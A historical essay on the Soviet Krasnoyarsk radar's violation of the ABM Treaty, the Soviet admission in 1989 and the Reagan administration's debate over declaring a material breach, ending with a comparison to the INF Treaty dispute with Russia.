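While Soviet diplomats were offering to trade the Krasnoyarsk radar for Thule and Fylingdales, at least some officials in Moscow already accepted the American finding. A memoir by two Soviet participants and papers from the Communist Party's files show roughly how the government chose the site, who knew the site broke the treaty, and what the government hoped to get for giving up the radar.

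### Choosing the site

Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, who both played important parts in Soviet arms control negotiations, described the decision to build the radar in *The Big Five*, published in English in 1995. Michael Krepon, an American arms control analyst, retells their account in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019). The Soviet military needed a radar to cover the north-eastern approaches. The treaty would have allowed one at a far northern site such as Norilsk, but Krepon writes that the weather would have made construction there brutal and that no infrastructure existed to support it.

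The point about infrastructure is exaggerated. Norilsk was already a mining city of well over 100,000 people, with a railway to a river port. But the railway did not connect to the rest of the Soviet network, so builders would have had to bring in heavy equipment by ship or air. Abalakovo, the inland site, already had a rail connection.

The government debated and studied the choice at length before it approved the inland site in September 1979, three months after Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II. Savel'yev and Detinov write that Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff, the military's central planning body, had the decisive influence, and that "the economic rationale proved the determining factor in making this choice". If foreigners asked, officials could say that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which was partly true.

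This account calls for caution because Savel'yev and Detinov published it after Moscow had admitted the violation, and Ustinov had died in 1984 and could not reply. People who had worked on the negotiations also had a motive to blame the military. But the CIA separately came to the same explanation. Hoffman (2010) writes in *The Glasnost tours* that in a 1986 paper the agency correctly identified the radar's purpose as early warning, and concluded that the Soviets had put it in the wrong place to be near transport and to save money. That paper stayed secret until 2000, so Savel'yev and Detinov could not have borrowed from it.

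Pike and Rich, who in 1984 had dismissed practical difficulties as the reason, underestimated how much Soviet planners would risk to save money. The planners did not foresee the American reaction, and Savel'yev and Detinov claim that nobody at the time could have imagined "such serious political complications". The loose exemption for space-tracking radars probably made the planners more confident. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, sent in September 1988, American negotiators put some of the blame on both countries for failing to settle clear criteria in 1972. They wrote that this failure had given the Soviets the "cover story" they apparently thought would make the radar acceptable.

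### Katayev's note

In a speech in San Francisco in November 1986, Robert Gates of the CIA accused the Soviet Union of breaking the ABM Treaty at Krasnoyarsk. Vitaly Katayev, deputy head of the department that supervised defence for the party's Central Committee, went through the speech point by point for his superiors, who had authority over the military and its industries.

Katayev agreed with Gates about the radar because its antenna faced the interior of the country, as he explained in his note of 24 December. He also recorded that the Soviet side had given the Americans "numerous explanations" about monitoring space, which the Americans disputed. Those explanations were meant to rebut the point he had just conceded.

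The public denials went on for almost three more years. In July 1988 Viktor Karpov, the Foreign Ministry's chief arms control expert, was still telling reporters that the radar was for tracking "space objects" and did not violate the treaty.

Katayev's note proves that officials at the centre of the party knew about the violation by the end of 1986, but not what Ustinov knew in 1979. The main evidence for that is the memoir, which says the government weighed a legal site against an illegal one and chose the illegal one, which was cheaper. The treaty has only one rule about where a warning radar may stand and which way it must face, so it is hard to believe that the planners were confused. The records support the conclusion that the Soviet Union knowingly violated the treaty for cost and convenience.

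### The retreat, 1987 to 1988

Mikhail Gorbachev inherited a half-finished radar when he became Soviet leader in 1985. On 23 October 1987 he told US Secretary of State George Shultz that construction would stop for a year. According to Hoffman, Shultz replied that the United States would accept only the radar's dismantling.

A month later six senior officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov and KGB head Viktor Chebrikov, signed and sent the party leadership the paper on the ABM Treaty that George Washington University has published. They suggested extending the halt beyond a year if the United States stopped work on its radar in Britain and agreed to talks about the American radars. They said Moscow could, as a "measure of last resort", dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries gave up their right to withdraw from the ABM Treaty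 for ten years.

In July 1988 Karpov said the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar verifiably if the United States agreed to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. He no longer mentioned the radars at Thule or Fylingdales. Moscow wanted the guarantee because the treaty restricted the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's research programme on defences against ballistic missiles. The newspaper linked the timing of the offer to a recommendation earlier that month by Reagan's senior advisers that he declare the radar a material breach.

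In a speech at Krasnoyarsk in September, Gorbachev offered to turn the radar into an international centre for space research. Shevardnadze took the idea to Washington a few days later, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records him arguing for it at length. Under his proposal, Soviet, American, Indian and Japanese scientists would work there and remove anything that broke the treaty. He asked Shultz to "imagine" that the radar was a violation, and then asked why anyone would destroy a building that science could use. The earlier offer to dismantle the radar in return for a promise not to withdraw from the treaty remained open.

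Shultz repeatedly asked what would be left standing at the site. He argued that if the radar survived under another name, the Soviet Union could convert it back, and the United States would lose the years of warning it counted on before any breakout. He did not object to a space centre on the site, or to the Soviets salvaging the electronics, as long as the phased-array radar was gone.

The two sides then argued over how much the Soviets would have to demolish. The following day, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Karpov offered to destroy the face of the transmitting antenna but wanted to keep the buildings. William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted both the transmitter and the receiver structures eliminated. Shevardnadze and Shultz could not agree on wording for a joint statement.

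Karpov and Burns met again over breakfast in New York on 27 September. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1988), Karpov said that the radar was useless for missile defence without its transmitter, and that scientists could pair the receiver with a smaller transmitter of another type. Burns asked how anyone could be sure that the Soviets would not reinstall the original parts. He proposed, as a rule of thumb, that getting the radar working again should take at least as long as building a new one. This was a sensible test because it judged the remedy by how well it guarded against breakout, but it left little room for Karpov's compromise. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313* (1988) set out the American position that the Soviets had to demolish both buildings and blow up their foundations.

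Karpov was frank that Moscow was reluctant to dismantle the radar because it had spent "perhaps as much as a billion rubles" on the site and faced considerable opposition at home to dismantling any of it. He readily acknowledged that the decision to build it dated from Brezhnev's time. He may have exaggerated the spending to strengthen his negotiating position. Even so, officials had chosen the site to save money and were now trying to salvage what they could of a very expensive building.

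In October 1988 the Soviet government handed the station to its Academy of Sciences without acknowledging a violation, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* reported. In December Gorbachev said the radar was "being dismantled". President-elect George H. W. Bush asked whether this was new, and two of Reagan's aides told him it did not appear to be. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on these weeks also quotes a briefing paper for Bush, which repeated that the United States would sign no further strategic arms agreement until Moscow resolved the violation, so Gorbachev could not expect better terms by waiting for the next President.

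### Wyoming and the speech to parliament

Shevardnadze announced in September 1989 that Moscow would dismantle the station completely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Gorbachev to Meet Next Year* (1989). He was meeting the new Secretary of State, James Baker, in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Krepon writes that Shevardnadze also told Baker that the station was an early-warning radar, put there for convenience and to save money. Two days after the talks ended, the American side told allied representatives that the Soviets had agreed to dismantle it "without preconditions", according to a record kept by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1989). Moscow no longer demanded the guarantee about the ABM Treaty that it had sought for more than a year.

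Shevardnadze admitted the violation publicly a month later, on 23 October, in a speech to the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* quotes him as saying that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty" while the Soviet Union was campaigning to preserve it. He said the government should have asked who had decided to build it and spend so much on it, and that taking it down would cost still more. He also mentioned complaints, apparently from the military, that the government was forgetting Soviet interests.

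Demolition seems to have been under way by October 1990, when a Moscow newspaper ran an article headed "Hitting a Secret Installation With a Sledgehammer". Readers disliked the waste, and Rabochaya Tribuna's *Alternative Uses for Krasnoyarsk Site Suggested* (1991) printed some of their letters the following January. One reader accepted that the military no longer needed the radar but wanted to use the complex to observe UFOs.

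Some resentment lasted much longer. When Russia was about to bring its new warning radar in the Krasnoyarsk region into service, *Plugging the Air Defense 'Gorbachev Gap'* (2017), from the state news agency Sputnik, described the radar as filling a hole that Gorbachev had left.

### Had the military misled the leadership?

Shevardnadze told the parliament that the leadership had needed time to "get acquainted with the whole truth" about the station. He put the time at four years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He implied that the military had deceived him and Gorbachev, and that the two men had rejected the American complaints in good faith.

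This is believable for the original decision. In 1979 Shevardnadze was a junior member of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, and junior members did not hear everything. In the same speech, excerpted in *Speech to the Plenary Session of the Supreme Soviet* (Shevardnadze, 1989), he said that he and Gorbachev had learned of the invasion of Afghanistan, a much more important matter than a radar in Siberia, from the radio and newspapers.

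The claim is hard to believe for the later years. Hoffman calls it dubious because Shevardnadze had signed the November 1987 paper. That paper is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it never states what the radar was for. It puts "violations" in quotation marks and reports the American accusation without accepting or refuting it. Shevardnadze's signature shows that he knew the American case in detail and was willing to trade away the equipment, but not that a general had told him the truth.

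Katayev's note is more damaging because it dates from eleven months earlier and came from the staff of the party's own Central Committee. The leadership therefore had advisers outside the General Staff who could tell it that Gates was right. The paper's first signatory, Lev Zaikov, was the Politburo member responsible for the defence industries, which Katayev's department covered. There is no proof that Shevardnadze read the note, but American officials had been explaining their objections since 1983, and anyone could check the main ones against the treaty and a map.

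The most likely explanation is that the military kept the new leaders poorly informed in 1985 and perhaps 1986, and that afterwards the leaders knew enough and preferred to bargain. They are unlikely to have remained poorly informed for four years.

### Whether the radar was part of a nationwide defence

American conservatives suspected a worse motive than saving money on the site. In 1988 the Reagan administration instructed delegates to repeat its claim that the Soviet Union might be preparing a nationwide defence. The activities they were to cite included the large radars, improved anti-aircraft missiles, rapid reloading of launchers and two smaller radars that the Soviets had moved from a test range to a site near Gomel, in present-day Belarus. The Gomel evidence was weak, and Shultz himself told Shevardnadze that he did not think it "a big enough deal to warrant all this trouble".

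Soviet records give the conservatives' case some support. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, which draws on Katayev's papers, describes the government as an active sponsor of missile defence research. In 1978, a year before it approved the Krasnoyarsk radar, the government approved two new systems, the A-135 to protect the Moscow region and the A-235 to protect "main administrative centers and military objects". Defending several places in this way would have broken the treaty. In July 1985 the leadership approved a much larger set of projects, including the S-550, a mobile or at least movable system for protecting especially important sites. The S-550 was due to begin flight tests in 1990, though the treaty banned even the testing of mobile land-based systems.

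The 1985 decision aimed to have the technology ready by 1995 in case a layered missile defence became necessary, but it did not commit the government to deploying it. Designers were due to finish only a draft of the A-235 by 1988, about two years after American analysts expected the Krasnoyarsk radar's exterior to be complete. That timing could still fit a plan for breakout, since radars take longest and so have to come first. But the programme included its own sensors, among them an airborne one and an advanced radar for telling warheads from decoys, so the planners were evidently not counting on early-warning radars for the precise work.

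The private paper of November 1987 also counts against the theory. It told the party leadership that American claims about a base for a territorial defence did "not correspond to reality". The officials who wrote it had less reason to lie to their own superiors than to Shultz, but the paper is evasive about Krasnoyarsk, so its denial is useful but not conclusive. Their readiness to give up the radar's equipment is better evidence. A government building a nationwide defence around such radars would hardly have offered to remove one of them in return for a promise that kept both sides in the ABM Treaty for another decade.

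Party officials also had a low opinion of their own technology. In February 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who later organised the congressional visit to Krasnoyarsk, asked to show Americans the missile-defence test range at Sary Shagan. The Pentagon said the site had lasers that could attack satellites. The Central Committee refused Velikhov's request after its staff warned that the visitors would quickly see how old the equipment was.

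Soviet officials wanted the option of a wider missile defence and funded research on it, but the records weaken the claim that they built the Krasnoyarsk radar for that purpose. Everything known about the siting decision suggests that they wanted to close a gap in the warning network and were reluctant to pay for building in the far north.

### Why Moscow gave way

American pressure did much to bring about the admission, mainly because it was consistent. Moscow offered a halt, a swap, a ten-year guarantee and a science centre, but Washington rejected each offer and repeated the same demand. Soviet diplomats had few Americans to appeal to, although three congressmen had briefly taken Moscow's side in 1987. According to Arms Control Wonk, Paul Warnke, who had negotiated for the Carter administration, testified to Congress at least twice that the radar was a violation. Robert McNamara, George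 Kennan and other well-known supporters of arms control rejected the Soviet explanation in print.

But the pressure mattered only because Gorbachev wanted START, the treaty to cut long-range nuclear forces by about half, which the United States refused to conclude while the radar stood. Shevardnadze himself linked his concessions to the treaty, saying in Wyoming that they made it "quite a realistic prospect", as The Press' *Arms treaty progress* (1989) reported. In October he told the parliament that dismantling the radar was "opening the way" to the agreement. A Soviet government with no interest in START could have kept the radar and accepted bad relations with the United States.

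SDI seems to have delayed the Soviet concession in this dispute, although it is sometimes credited with forcing such concessions. Moscow demanded the 1988 guarantee as a way to restrain SDI, and held back the dismantling until it dropped that demand. Podvig similarly thinks SDI complicated arms control in general more than it helped. By September 1989 the programme also looked less threatening. Congress had repeatedly cut its funds, and the Bush administration had reduced its goal from a shield against a full attack to a limited defence against accidental launches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty*.

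At the Wyoming talks the Soviets also stopped making START depend on an agreement about missile defence. In his earlier history of the ABM Treaty, Podvig dates this change to September 1987. The Office of the Historian and the American record from the time both put it in September 1989, which fits better with the conditions that Karpov and Shevardnadze were still setting in 1988. But when Moscow signed START in 1991, it still declared that START could work only if both sides kept to the ABM Treaty.

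These reasons don't explain why Shevardnadze admitted the violation. The American instructions of 1988 required demolition but not an admission. He could have torn down the radar as a goodwill gesture and kept saying it was for tracking satellites, as Karpov had in July 1988. Instead, he told the Soviet parliament that the government had broken the treaty, in the first report of its kind by a foreign minister in more than 50 years.

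Gorbachev's domestic politics explain the admission better than anything Washington did. His reforms depended on greater openness and on discrediting how Brezhnev's generation had governed. The radar was a good example because a few officials had secretly made a decision that was costly for the country. Shevardnadze cited it alongside the war in Afghanistan to argue that the legislature should have a say in foreign and defence policy. The secrecy also gave him an excuse for his own denials, which may be why he was so vague about when he had learned the truth.

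Hoffman gives some of the credit to Velikhov, whose tours had shown that the state could open a secret site to foreigners without disaster. The September 1987 visit may have influenced the decision to halt construction, which came only weeks later, but its connection to a speech two years later is weaker.

Shevardnadze's admission also had some diplomatic use. A senior State Department official called it "encouraging" and said that the straighter the Soviets were about such issues, the more confidence there would be. Shevardnadze said the decision to dismantle the radar gave Moscow the "legal and moral right" to insist on a clear answer about the American radars in Greenland and England.

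## Violation, material breach and the choice of response

For six years the United States told the Soviet Union that the Krasnoyarsk radar was illegal, but it never declared the radar a material breach of the ABM Treaty. In treaty law, a material breach is a violation serious enough to entitle the other party to suspend or end the treaty. On 6 July 1988 Reagan and his senior advisers discussed whether he should declare one. They agreed that Moscow had broken the treaty but disagreed about how the United States should respond.

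### What each label allows

A violation is any failure to do what an agreement requires. Reagan insisted that no treaty violation was "a minor matter". A country that finds a violation can always respond within the treaty's limits, for example by protesting, refusing new agreements or building weapons that the treaty permits.

International law also allows some responses, which lawyers now call countermeasures, that would otherwise break the treaty. In late 1988, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci sent the White House a report summarizing the conditions, attached to his *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Carlucci*. The response must be necessary to end, prevent or remedy the violation, and it must not be out of proportion to the violation and the harm. It is also allowed only if no genuine negotiation that promises to settle the matter is under way. The United States relied on the same doctrine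 when it began withholding New START data in 2023.

Whether an act is militarily significant is a separate question from whether it is legal. The radioactive debris that drifted out of the Soviet Union from underground tests was a violation with no military significance, while the SS-19 missile was militarily significant but legal. A violation's military significance gives the injured country no separate legal right, but it affects how large a response is proportionate and who is willing to help. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, observed that countries seldom help enforce a rule when the violation does not endanger them.

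The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a material breach as either repudiating a treaty outright or breaking a rule that is essential to achieving its "object or purpose". The United States has signed but not ratified the convention, though it accepts much of it as customary law. When one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it.

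The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the convention, explained that "essential" provisions include a treaty's central promise and can also include supporting provisions that a party considered essential to making the treaty work. A country that expelled every inspector might therefore commit a material breach even if it added no weapons. This mattered for Krasnoyarsk because nobody had proved that the Soviet Union was building a nationwide missile defence, the main thing the ABM Treaty prohibited. The rule on where radars could be built supported that prohibition by giving each side years of warning of such a defence.

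Reagan's advisers disagreed about whether the United States had to declare a material breach before it could exceed the treaty's limits in response to a Soviet violation. The National Security Council staff wrote that it did, in a paper attached to Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*. The Pentagon argued in a later report that a proportionate response needed no such declaration. If the Pentagon was right, the declaration would have mattered mostly as a political signal. The United States would have needed it only to suspend or end the treaty, which already let either party withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

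### Fred Iklé's question

The American strategist Fred Iklé had studied this problem almost thirty years earlier. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection would deter a government from cheating only if it feared that the consequences would outweigh its gains. He developed the argument in "After Detection—What?", a January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*, and later headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

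Iklé was writing mainly about a proposed ban on nuclear tests. Experts were concentrating on how to detect a secret test, and he thought they were neglecting what would happen afterwards. A government might cheat even if it expected to be caught, as long as it thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". He expected little from world opinion because "memory is so short". He also predicted that the injured country would hesitate to impose sanctions if they endangered other policies that seemed more promising than punishing a past violation. This fairly describes the State Department in 1988, which had a treaty on long-range missiles to protect.

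According to Roberts, Iklé doubted that political and economic sanctions would work without military ones. He divided military sanctions into restorative measures, which return the military balance to what it would have been without the agreement, and punitive measures, which leave the violator worse off than before. He summed up the violator's view of restorative measures as "heads you lose, tails we're even", and thought they deterred poorly.

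Some simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose that cheating is worth G to a government if nobody detects it, and that the chance of detection is p. If the victim only restores the balance, the violator ends up with nothing when detected and with G otherwise, so its expected gain is:

(1 − p) × G

This is positive unless detection is certain. If the victim also imposes a penalty C, the expected gain becomes:

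(1 − p) × G − p × C

With a 90 percent chance of detection, a penalty of just over one-ninth of G is enough to make cheating unprofitable. But this assumes the victim always responds. If it responds to only half of the violations it detects, and the violator keeps its gain the rest of the time, the penalty has to exceed about 1.2 times G. Even perfect detection would only reduce that to G. Under these assumptions, a country benefits much more from responding reliably than from improving its satellites.

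Iklé answered that a country had to show in advance that it would make a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defence and risking a sharper military competition. He doubted that the United States would do so.

### The case for declaring a breach

The *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, published in Foreign Relations of the United States, record that on 6 July Reagan asked his advisers what declaring the radar a material breach would achieve and what it would risk. Colin Powell, the national security adviser, reported that the Defense Department, the Director of Central Intelligence, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the White House science office all thought the radar met the definition, but that the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not.

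Those who thought the Krasnoyarsk radar was a material breach of the ABM Treaty had the better legal argument. All the agencies agreed that the rule against such radars was essential to the treaty because of the warning it provided. Most also agreed that the Soviet Union had already used up some of that warning time by constructing the radar's buildings.

The State Department and the Joint Chiefs pointed out that four years had passed since the discovery, that Washington had already called the radar a serious violation, that work had apparently stopped, and that Moscow had hinted it might remove the radar as part of a new treaty. These were good reasons for patience, but the rule was still essential. General Robert Herres, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made the more legal objection that there could be no material breach until the radar was switched on. He called it a "structure (which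 someday could house a radar)". Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, held a similar view. The three congressmen who visited the site in 1987 had made much the same argument, which has the same weakness.

Carlucci argued for declaring a material breach because "verification is worthless without compliance", and he doubted that any future President would act if Reagan did not. Supporters also believed that "material breach" was the honest description, and that failing to use it would lead Moscow to think Washington was not serious. Twenty senators had urged Reagan to make the declaration. Attorney General Edwin Meese compared the Soviet Union to a burglar who climbs in through a window and back out, but has still committed a crime. Meese said at one point that the question was not a political issue, and later that it was "not a legal issue; it's a political issue".

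### Five reasons against it

The opponents' best argument was that the United States had no response ready. No agency was proposing to suspend any part of the treaty, and the administration had no military programme it wanted to start in reply. The staff paper listed five likely consequences of declaring a breach under those conditions:

1. Other governments and the public might wrongly conclude that the United States was rapidly leaving the ABM Treaty before Reagan's term ended.
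2. Congress might then pass laws to keep the country inside the treaty, which could weaken the American negotiating position and restrict the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI).
3. If time passed without a response, the United States would keep its legal right to act but find it politically harder to do so.
4. The Soviet leadership might read a declaration without action as weakness.
5. All of this could damage American compliance policy and its effect on later Soviet behaviour.

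The first two reasons depend on people taking the declaration too seriously, and the next two depend on them no longer taking it seriously. Both could happen, because Congress and the allies might fear a withdrawal in July, and Moscow might have stopped expecting one by December.

Some remarks at the meeting made the first fear more reasonable. William Graham, the President's science adviser, said openly that he objected to the ABM Treaty and thought American research would do better without it. Meese suggested that the response could be "to deploy SDI". Max Kampelman, a senior arms control negotiator, warned that "material breach" were "magic words" that people would understand as preparation for withdrawal. Paul Nitze, another veteran negotiator, expected the Soviets to use the Vienna Convention's dispute procedures to delay the matter for years, and thought the declaration would have no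 practical benefit.

Alan Kranowitz, who handled relations with Congress, added that both chambers had repeatedly voted to call the radar a violation, but that most House members would not know what "material breach" meant. He expected Senator Sam Nunn to hold hearings that would fill September.

Soon after the meeting, the Los Angeles Times' *Accuse Soviets of ABM Breach, Reagan Urged* reported that agencies had recommended the accusation by three to two, with the Defense Department, CIA Director William Webster and William Burns of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in favour. The minutes record no vote. Webster said he thought the radar was a material breach, but that he had no comment on policy. Burns wanted to threaten the declaration at the treaty's coming five-year review, and have Reagan make it only if the Soviets refused to change their position.

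### Two options and a compromise

The two options the staff gave Reagan differed less than the argument over them suggests. Under both, American delegates would tell the Soviets at the review that the radar was a significant violation, reserve the right to respond, and repeat that there would be no new strategic treaties until Moscow resolved it. The Pentagon would then study possible responses. Under Option 1, the delegates would also warn of a declaration of material breach, which Reagan would make afterwards if the Soviet response was unsatisfactory. Under Option 2, he would say only that the radar continued to "raise questions of material breach". Even under Option 1, he would announce that he was taking no action for the time being.

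In *Memorandum From William Heiser, William Tobey, and Robert Linhard*, three members of the National Security Council staff recommended a path between the two. They doubted that Reagan could explain a declaration in July 1988 or that it would strengthen his compliance policy. Nothing at the site had changed, so reporters would ask why he was acting now. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs might have to tell Congress that the Chiefs did not consider the unfinished radar militarily significant. The three also acknowledged that earlier attempts to agree on responses to Soviet violations had mostly failed.

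Reagan accepted their approach in August in *National Security Decision Directive 312*, which Foreign Relations of the United States also reproduces. Under the directive, delegates would warn that the United States "will have to consider" declaring a material breach, and the Pentagon would prepare responses by 1 November. The White House made the warning public on 8 August in a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988).

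The review took place in Geneva from 24 to 31 August. Over lunch on the first day, the Soviet delegate, Viktor Karpov, told Burns that Moscow recognised the radar was in the wrong place, according to the State Department. He suggested fitting electronic or physical baffles so that the beam could only track satellites, and letting Americans inspect the radar to confirm this. He later suggested that the two countries run the station together. He also wanted a joint statement expressing satisfaction with the ABM Treaty, and asked the Americans not to humiliate Moscow over any concession.

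Burns rejected each proposal because leaving the radar standing would not restore the warning time. He could not have offered much of a joint statement in any case, because his instructions, published by the State Department, forbade any wording that described mutual vulnerability, the idea behind the ABM Treaty, as a workable long-term basis for security. The Reagan administration was demanding strict compliance with a treaty whose central idea it hoped to replace. This gave Moscow a reason to ask what it would gain by complying, though it did not excuse the radar.

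The review ended without a joint statement. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the American statement called new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" while the radar stood. A State Department spokeswoman said this was not a new policy. Reagan did not carry out the threat to declare a material breach. According to the State Department, he wrote in his diary two days before he left office that there was no time to change the finding.

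### The Pentagon's eleven responses

The Pentagon's study shows why the threat was hard to carry out. Carlucci, who had argued for the declaration in July, sent the White House eleven possible responses, judged against thirteen criteria, including cost, proportionality, timeliness and leverage over Moscow. None met all the criteria.

Eight of the responses were military programmes. The United States could keep some missile submarines or B-52 bombers that it planned to retire, deploy 50 more Minuteman III missiles, or develop decoys and other ways to help its warheads penetrate a defence. It could also speed up parts of SDI or deploy a limited missile defence at one or more sites. Three were policy changes, such as relaxing restrictions on SDI tests or refusing to attend a meeting of the Standing Consultative Commission.

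The decoys would have matched the violation best, since they would counter the defence that the radar might one day support. But Carlucci thought Congress was unlikely to provide the new money that every programme needed, and he saw "only limited military utility" in any of the options. The Pentagon had also considered delaying the retirement of two submarines by a year, but dropped the idea because both would run out of fuel during 1989. An SDI experiment that went beyond the treaty was at least two years away. Skipping the commission meeting was the only immediately available option that would break the treaty unless it counted as a lawful response.

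Carlucci judged that Reagan had already taken "a most fitting political response" by refusing to conclude new treaties on strategic weapons and missile defence until Moscow resolved the violation. That condition predated the study. Kampelman mentioned it in July as established policy, and the White House repeated it in a December statement (Reagan Library, 1988).

The condition had practical advantages over everything on the Pentagon's list. It required no money and no vote in Congress, it took effect at once, and Reagan or his successor could lift it the day the radar came down. It also withheld something Gorbachev wanted. In Iklé's terms, demolition was mainly a restorative remedy, but it was also costly for Moscow.

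The policy was selective, however. Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with Gorbachev in December 1987, while the radar was still standing, and the treaty came into force the following June. Washington was willing to sign agreements with a government it had found in violation if those agreements did not depend on limits to missile defence, as deep cuts in long-range missiles would. Negotiators did not finish START until 1991, so neither Reagan nor Bush ever had to enforce the condition by rejecting a completed treaty because of the radar.

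### The SALT II decision of 1986

Reagan had responded differently to Soviet violations of SALT II. In June 1985 he gave Moscow more time to correct them and said he would also consider whether it slowed its military build-up and negotiated seriously. On 27 May 1986 he decided that it had failed on all three counts and ended American observance of both SALT II and the 1972 Interim Agreement. In his 1987 compliance report, Reagan called the "continuing pattern" of Soviet noncompliance his primary reason for the decision.

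The decision took practical effect on 28 November 1986, when the United States exceeded a SALT II limit by deploying its 131st heavy bomber equipped for cruise missiles. Reagan still promised that the United States would not deploy more strategic missiles and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union did, as long as the threat did not change significantly.

Reagan did not need to prove a material breach to abandon the SALT limits, because the United States was observing them only as a political commitment. The Interim Agreement had already expired, and SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the United States had ratified it. The ABM Treaty was in force and had no end date, so abandoning it would have had much greater legal and diplomatic consequences.

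Ending observance of SALT II freed the United States from the limits, but it did not correct the violations. Reagan reported that the Soviets had taken no corrective action on any SALT II violation. The SS-25 missile, for example, remained in service. After the decision he stopped covering SALT II in the main findings of the compliance report, so the government also gave up much of the public record of Soviet conduct under the treaty. Kampelman nevertheless cited SALT II in July 1988 as proof that the administration took compliance seriously. The decision did show that the United States would act, but the Soviets lost little that they valued, since they too were now free of the limits.

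### The INF Treaty finding

In a July 2014 finding, the State Department accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty's ban on possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched cruise missiles of the prohibited range, and on possessing or producing their launchers. The Joint Chiefs were much more worried about this than they had been about the unfinished Krasnoyarsk radar in 1988. In October, their chairman, General Martin Dempsey, told senators that Russia's violations required a "strategic response".

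Congress acted that December, and the text of its law appears in the notes to *Title 22* of the U.S. Code. Members declared that it was in American interests for the treaty to survive and for Russia to return to "full and verifiable compliance". They gave the President 90 days, until 19 March 2015, to report on:

- the effect of the violation on the United States and its allies in Europe and East Asia
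- his plan for resolving it, including diplomacy and joint responses with allies
- the verification measures that would give confidence in a Russian return to compliance
- whether the violation was a material breach, and whether the United States should stay in the treaty if it continued.

The last item was the question Reagan's advisers had debated in secret in July 1988, which the public learned about mainly from leaks. Congress now required by law that it be answered in an unclassified report, although the President could add a classified annex. Congress also required the Secretaries of State and Defense to brief the committees every six months, and the President to notify the committees promptly if he determined that Russia had deployed the missile or intended to.

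In December 2017 Congress added a faster warning by requiring the Director of National Intelligence to notify the committees within 15 days of determining that Russia had developed, tested or deployed a system inconsistent with the treaty. The heading of the statutory section already referred to a "material breach" by Russia. The briefings and notices are now required only while the treaty is in force, apparently because of amendments Congress passed in December 2019, after the treaty had ended.

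These duties improved on the annual report by requiring a plan and a test of success, and the six-monthly briefings made it harder for an administration to announce a finding and then fail to act on it. But Congress could not make the plan work. Russian officials continued to insist that the missile's range was within the limit and that any dispute was merely technical.

On 4 December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach of the INF Treaty, a step Reagan had not taken in the Krasnoyarsk dispute. He gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia then suspended the treaty too. The treaty ended on 2 August. The Trump administration used both legal routes, suspending the treaty because of the breach and leaving it through the withdrawal clause.

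### Why the outcomes differed

American impatience explains little of the difference. The Soviet Union admitted the radar violation a little over six years after the United States detected the building, and the INF Treaty ended about five years after the 2014 finding. Doubts about the evidence do not explain the difference either, because NATO's foreign ministers supported the American finding in December 2018 even though the evidence was less visible than the radar.

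How much the violator had to give up to comply probably mattered more. The Soviet Union could give up the Krasnoyarsk radar and still legally build a warning radar on its coast. It would lose a great deal of money but keep the capability it wanted. The INF Treaty banned missiles like Russia's everywhere, so Russia could comply only by giving up the weapon. The radar was also three to four years from operating when Reagan's advisers discussed it, whereas Russia had already deployed its missiles.

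Gorbachev also wanted START, a new treaty with Washington that would cut both arsenals deeply. Russia wanted to extend New START, which was due to expire in 2021, but this was a weaker inducement because an extension would only have prolonged existing limits.

Gorbachev could blame his predecessors too. Carlucci recounted in July 1988 that when an American official asked the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, who had been dumb enough to build the radar there, Yazov replied that it had not happened on his watch. Vladimir Putin had led Russia as president or prime minister since 1999, so he would have had to admit a violation by his own government.

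The Reagan and Trump administrations also valued the threatened treaties differently. Graham and some others wanted to leave the ABM Treaty, but most of Reagan's advisers said they did not, and the Senate had voted 93 to 2 in February 1987 to demand that the radar be dismantled. Soviet leaders could therefore expect the treaty to continue if they complied. President Trump was less attached to the INF Treaty, which did not restrict China's large force of similar missiles, so Russian leaders had less reason to expect that correcting the violation would save it.

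Writing for Arms Control Wonk in November 2019, Michael Krepon compared the two cases and called his assessment speculative. He argued that the Russian General Staff, like its Soviet predecessor, resented the concessions Gorbachev had made in the INF Treaty and wanted the missiles back, and that Putin agreed. He cited the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, who wrote that Gorbachev often accepted sudden compromises without consulting his experts. Dobrynin considered the loss of the missiles in Asia a major concession because they were part of the Soviet defences against China and American bases.

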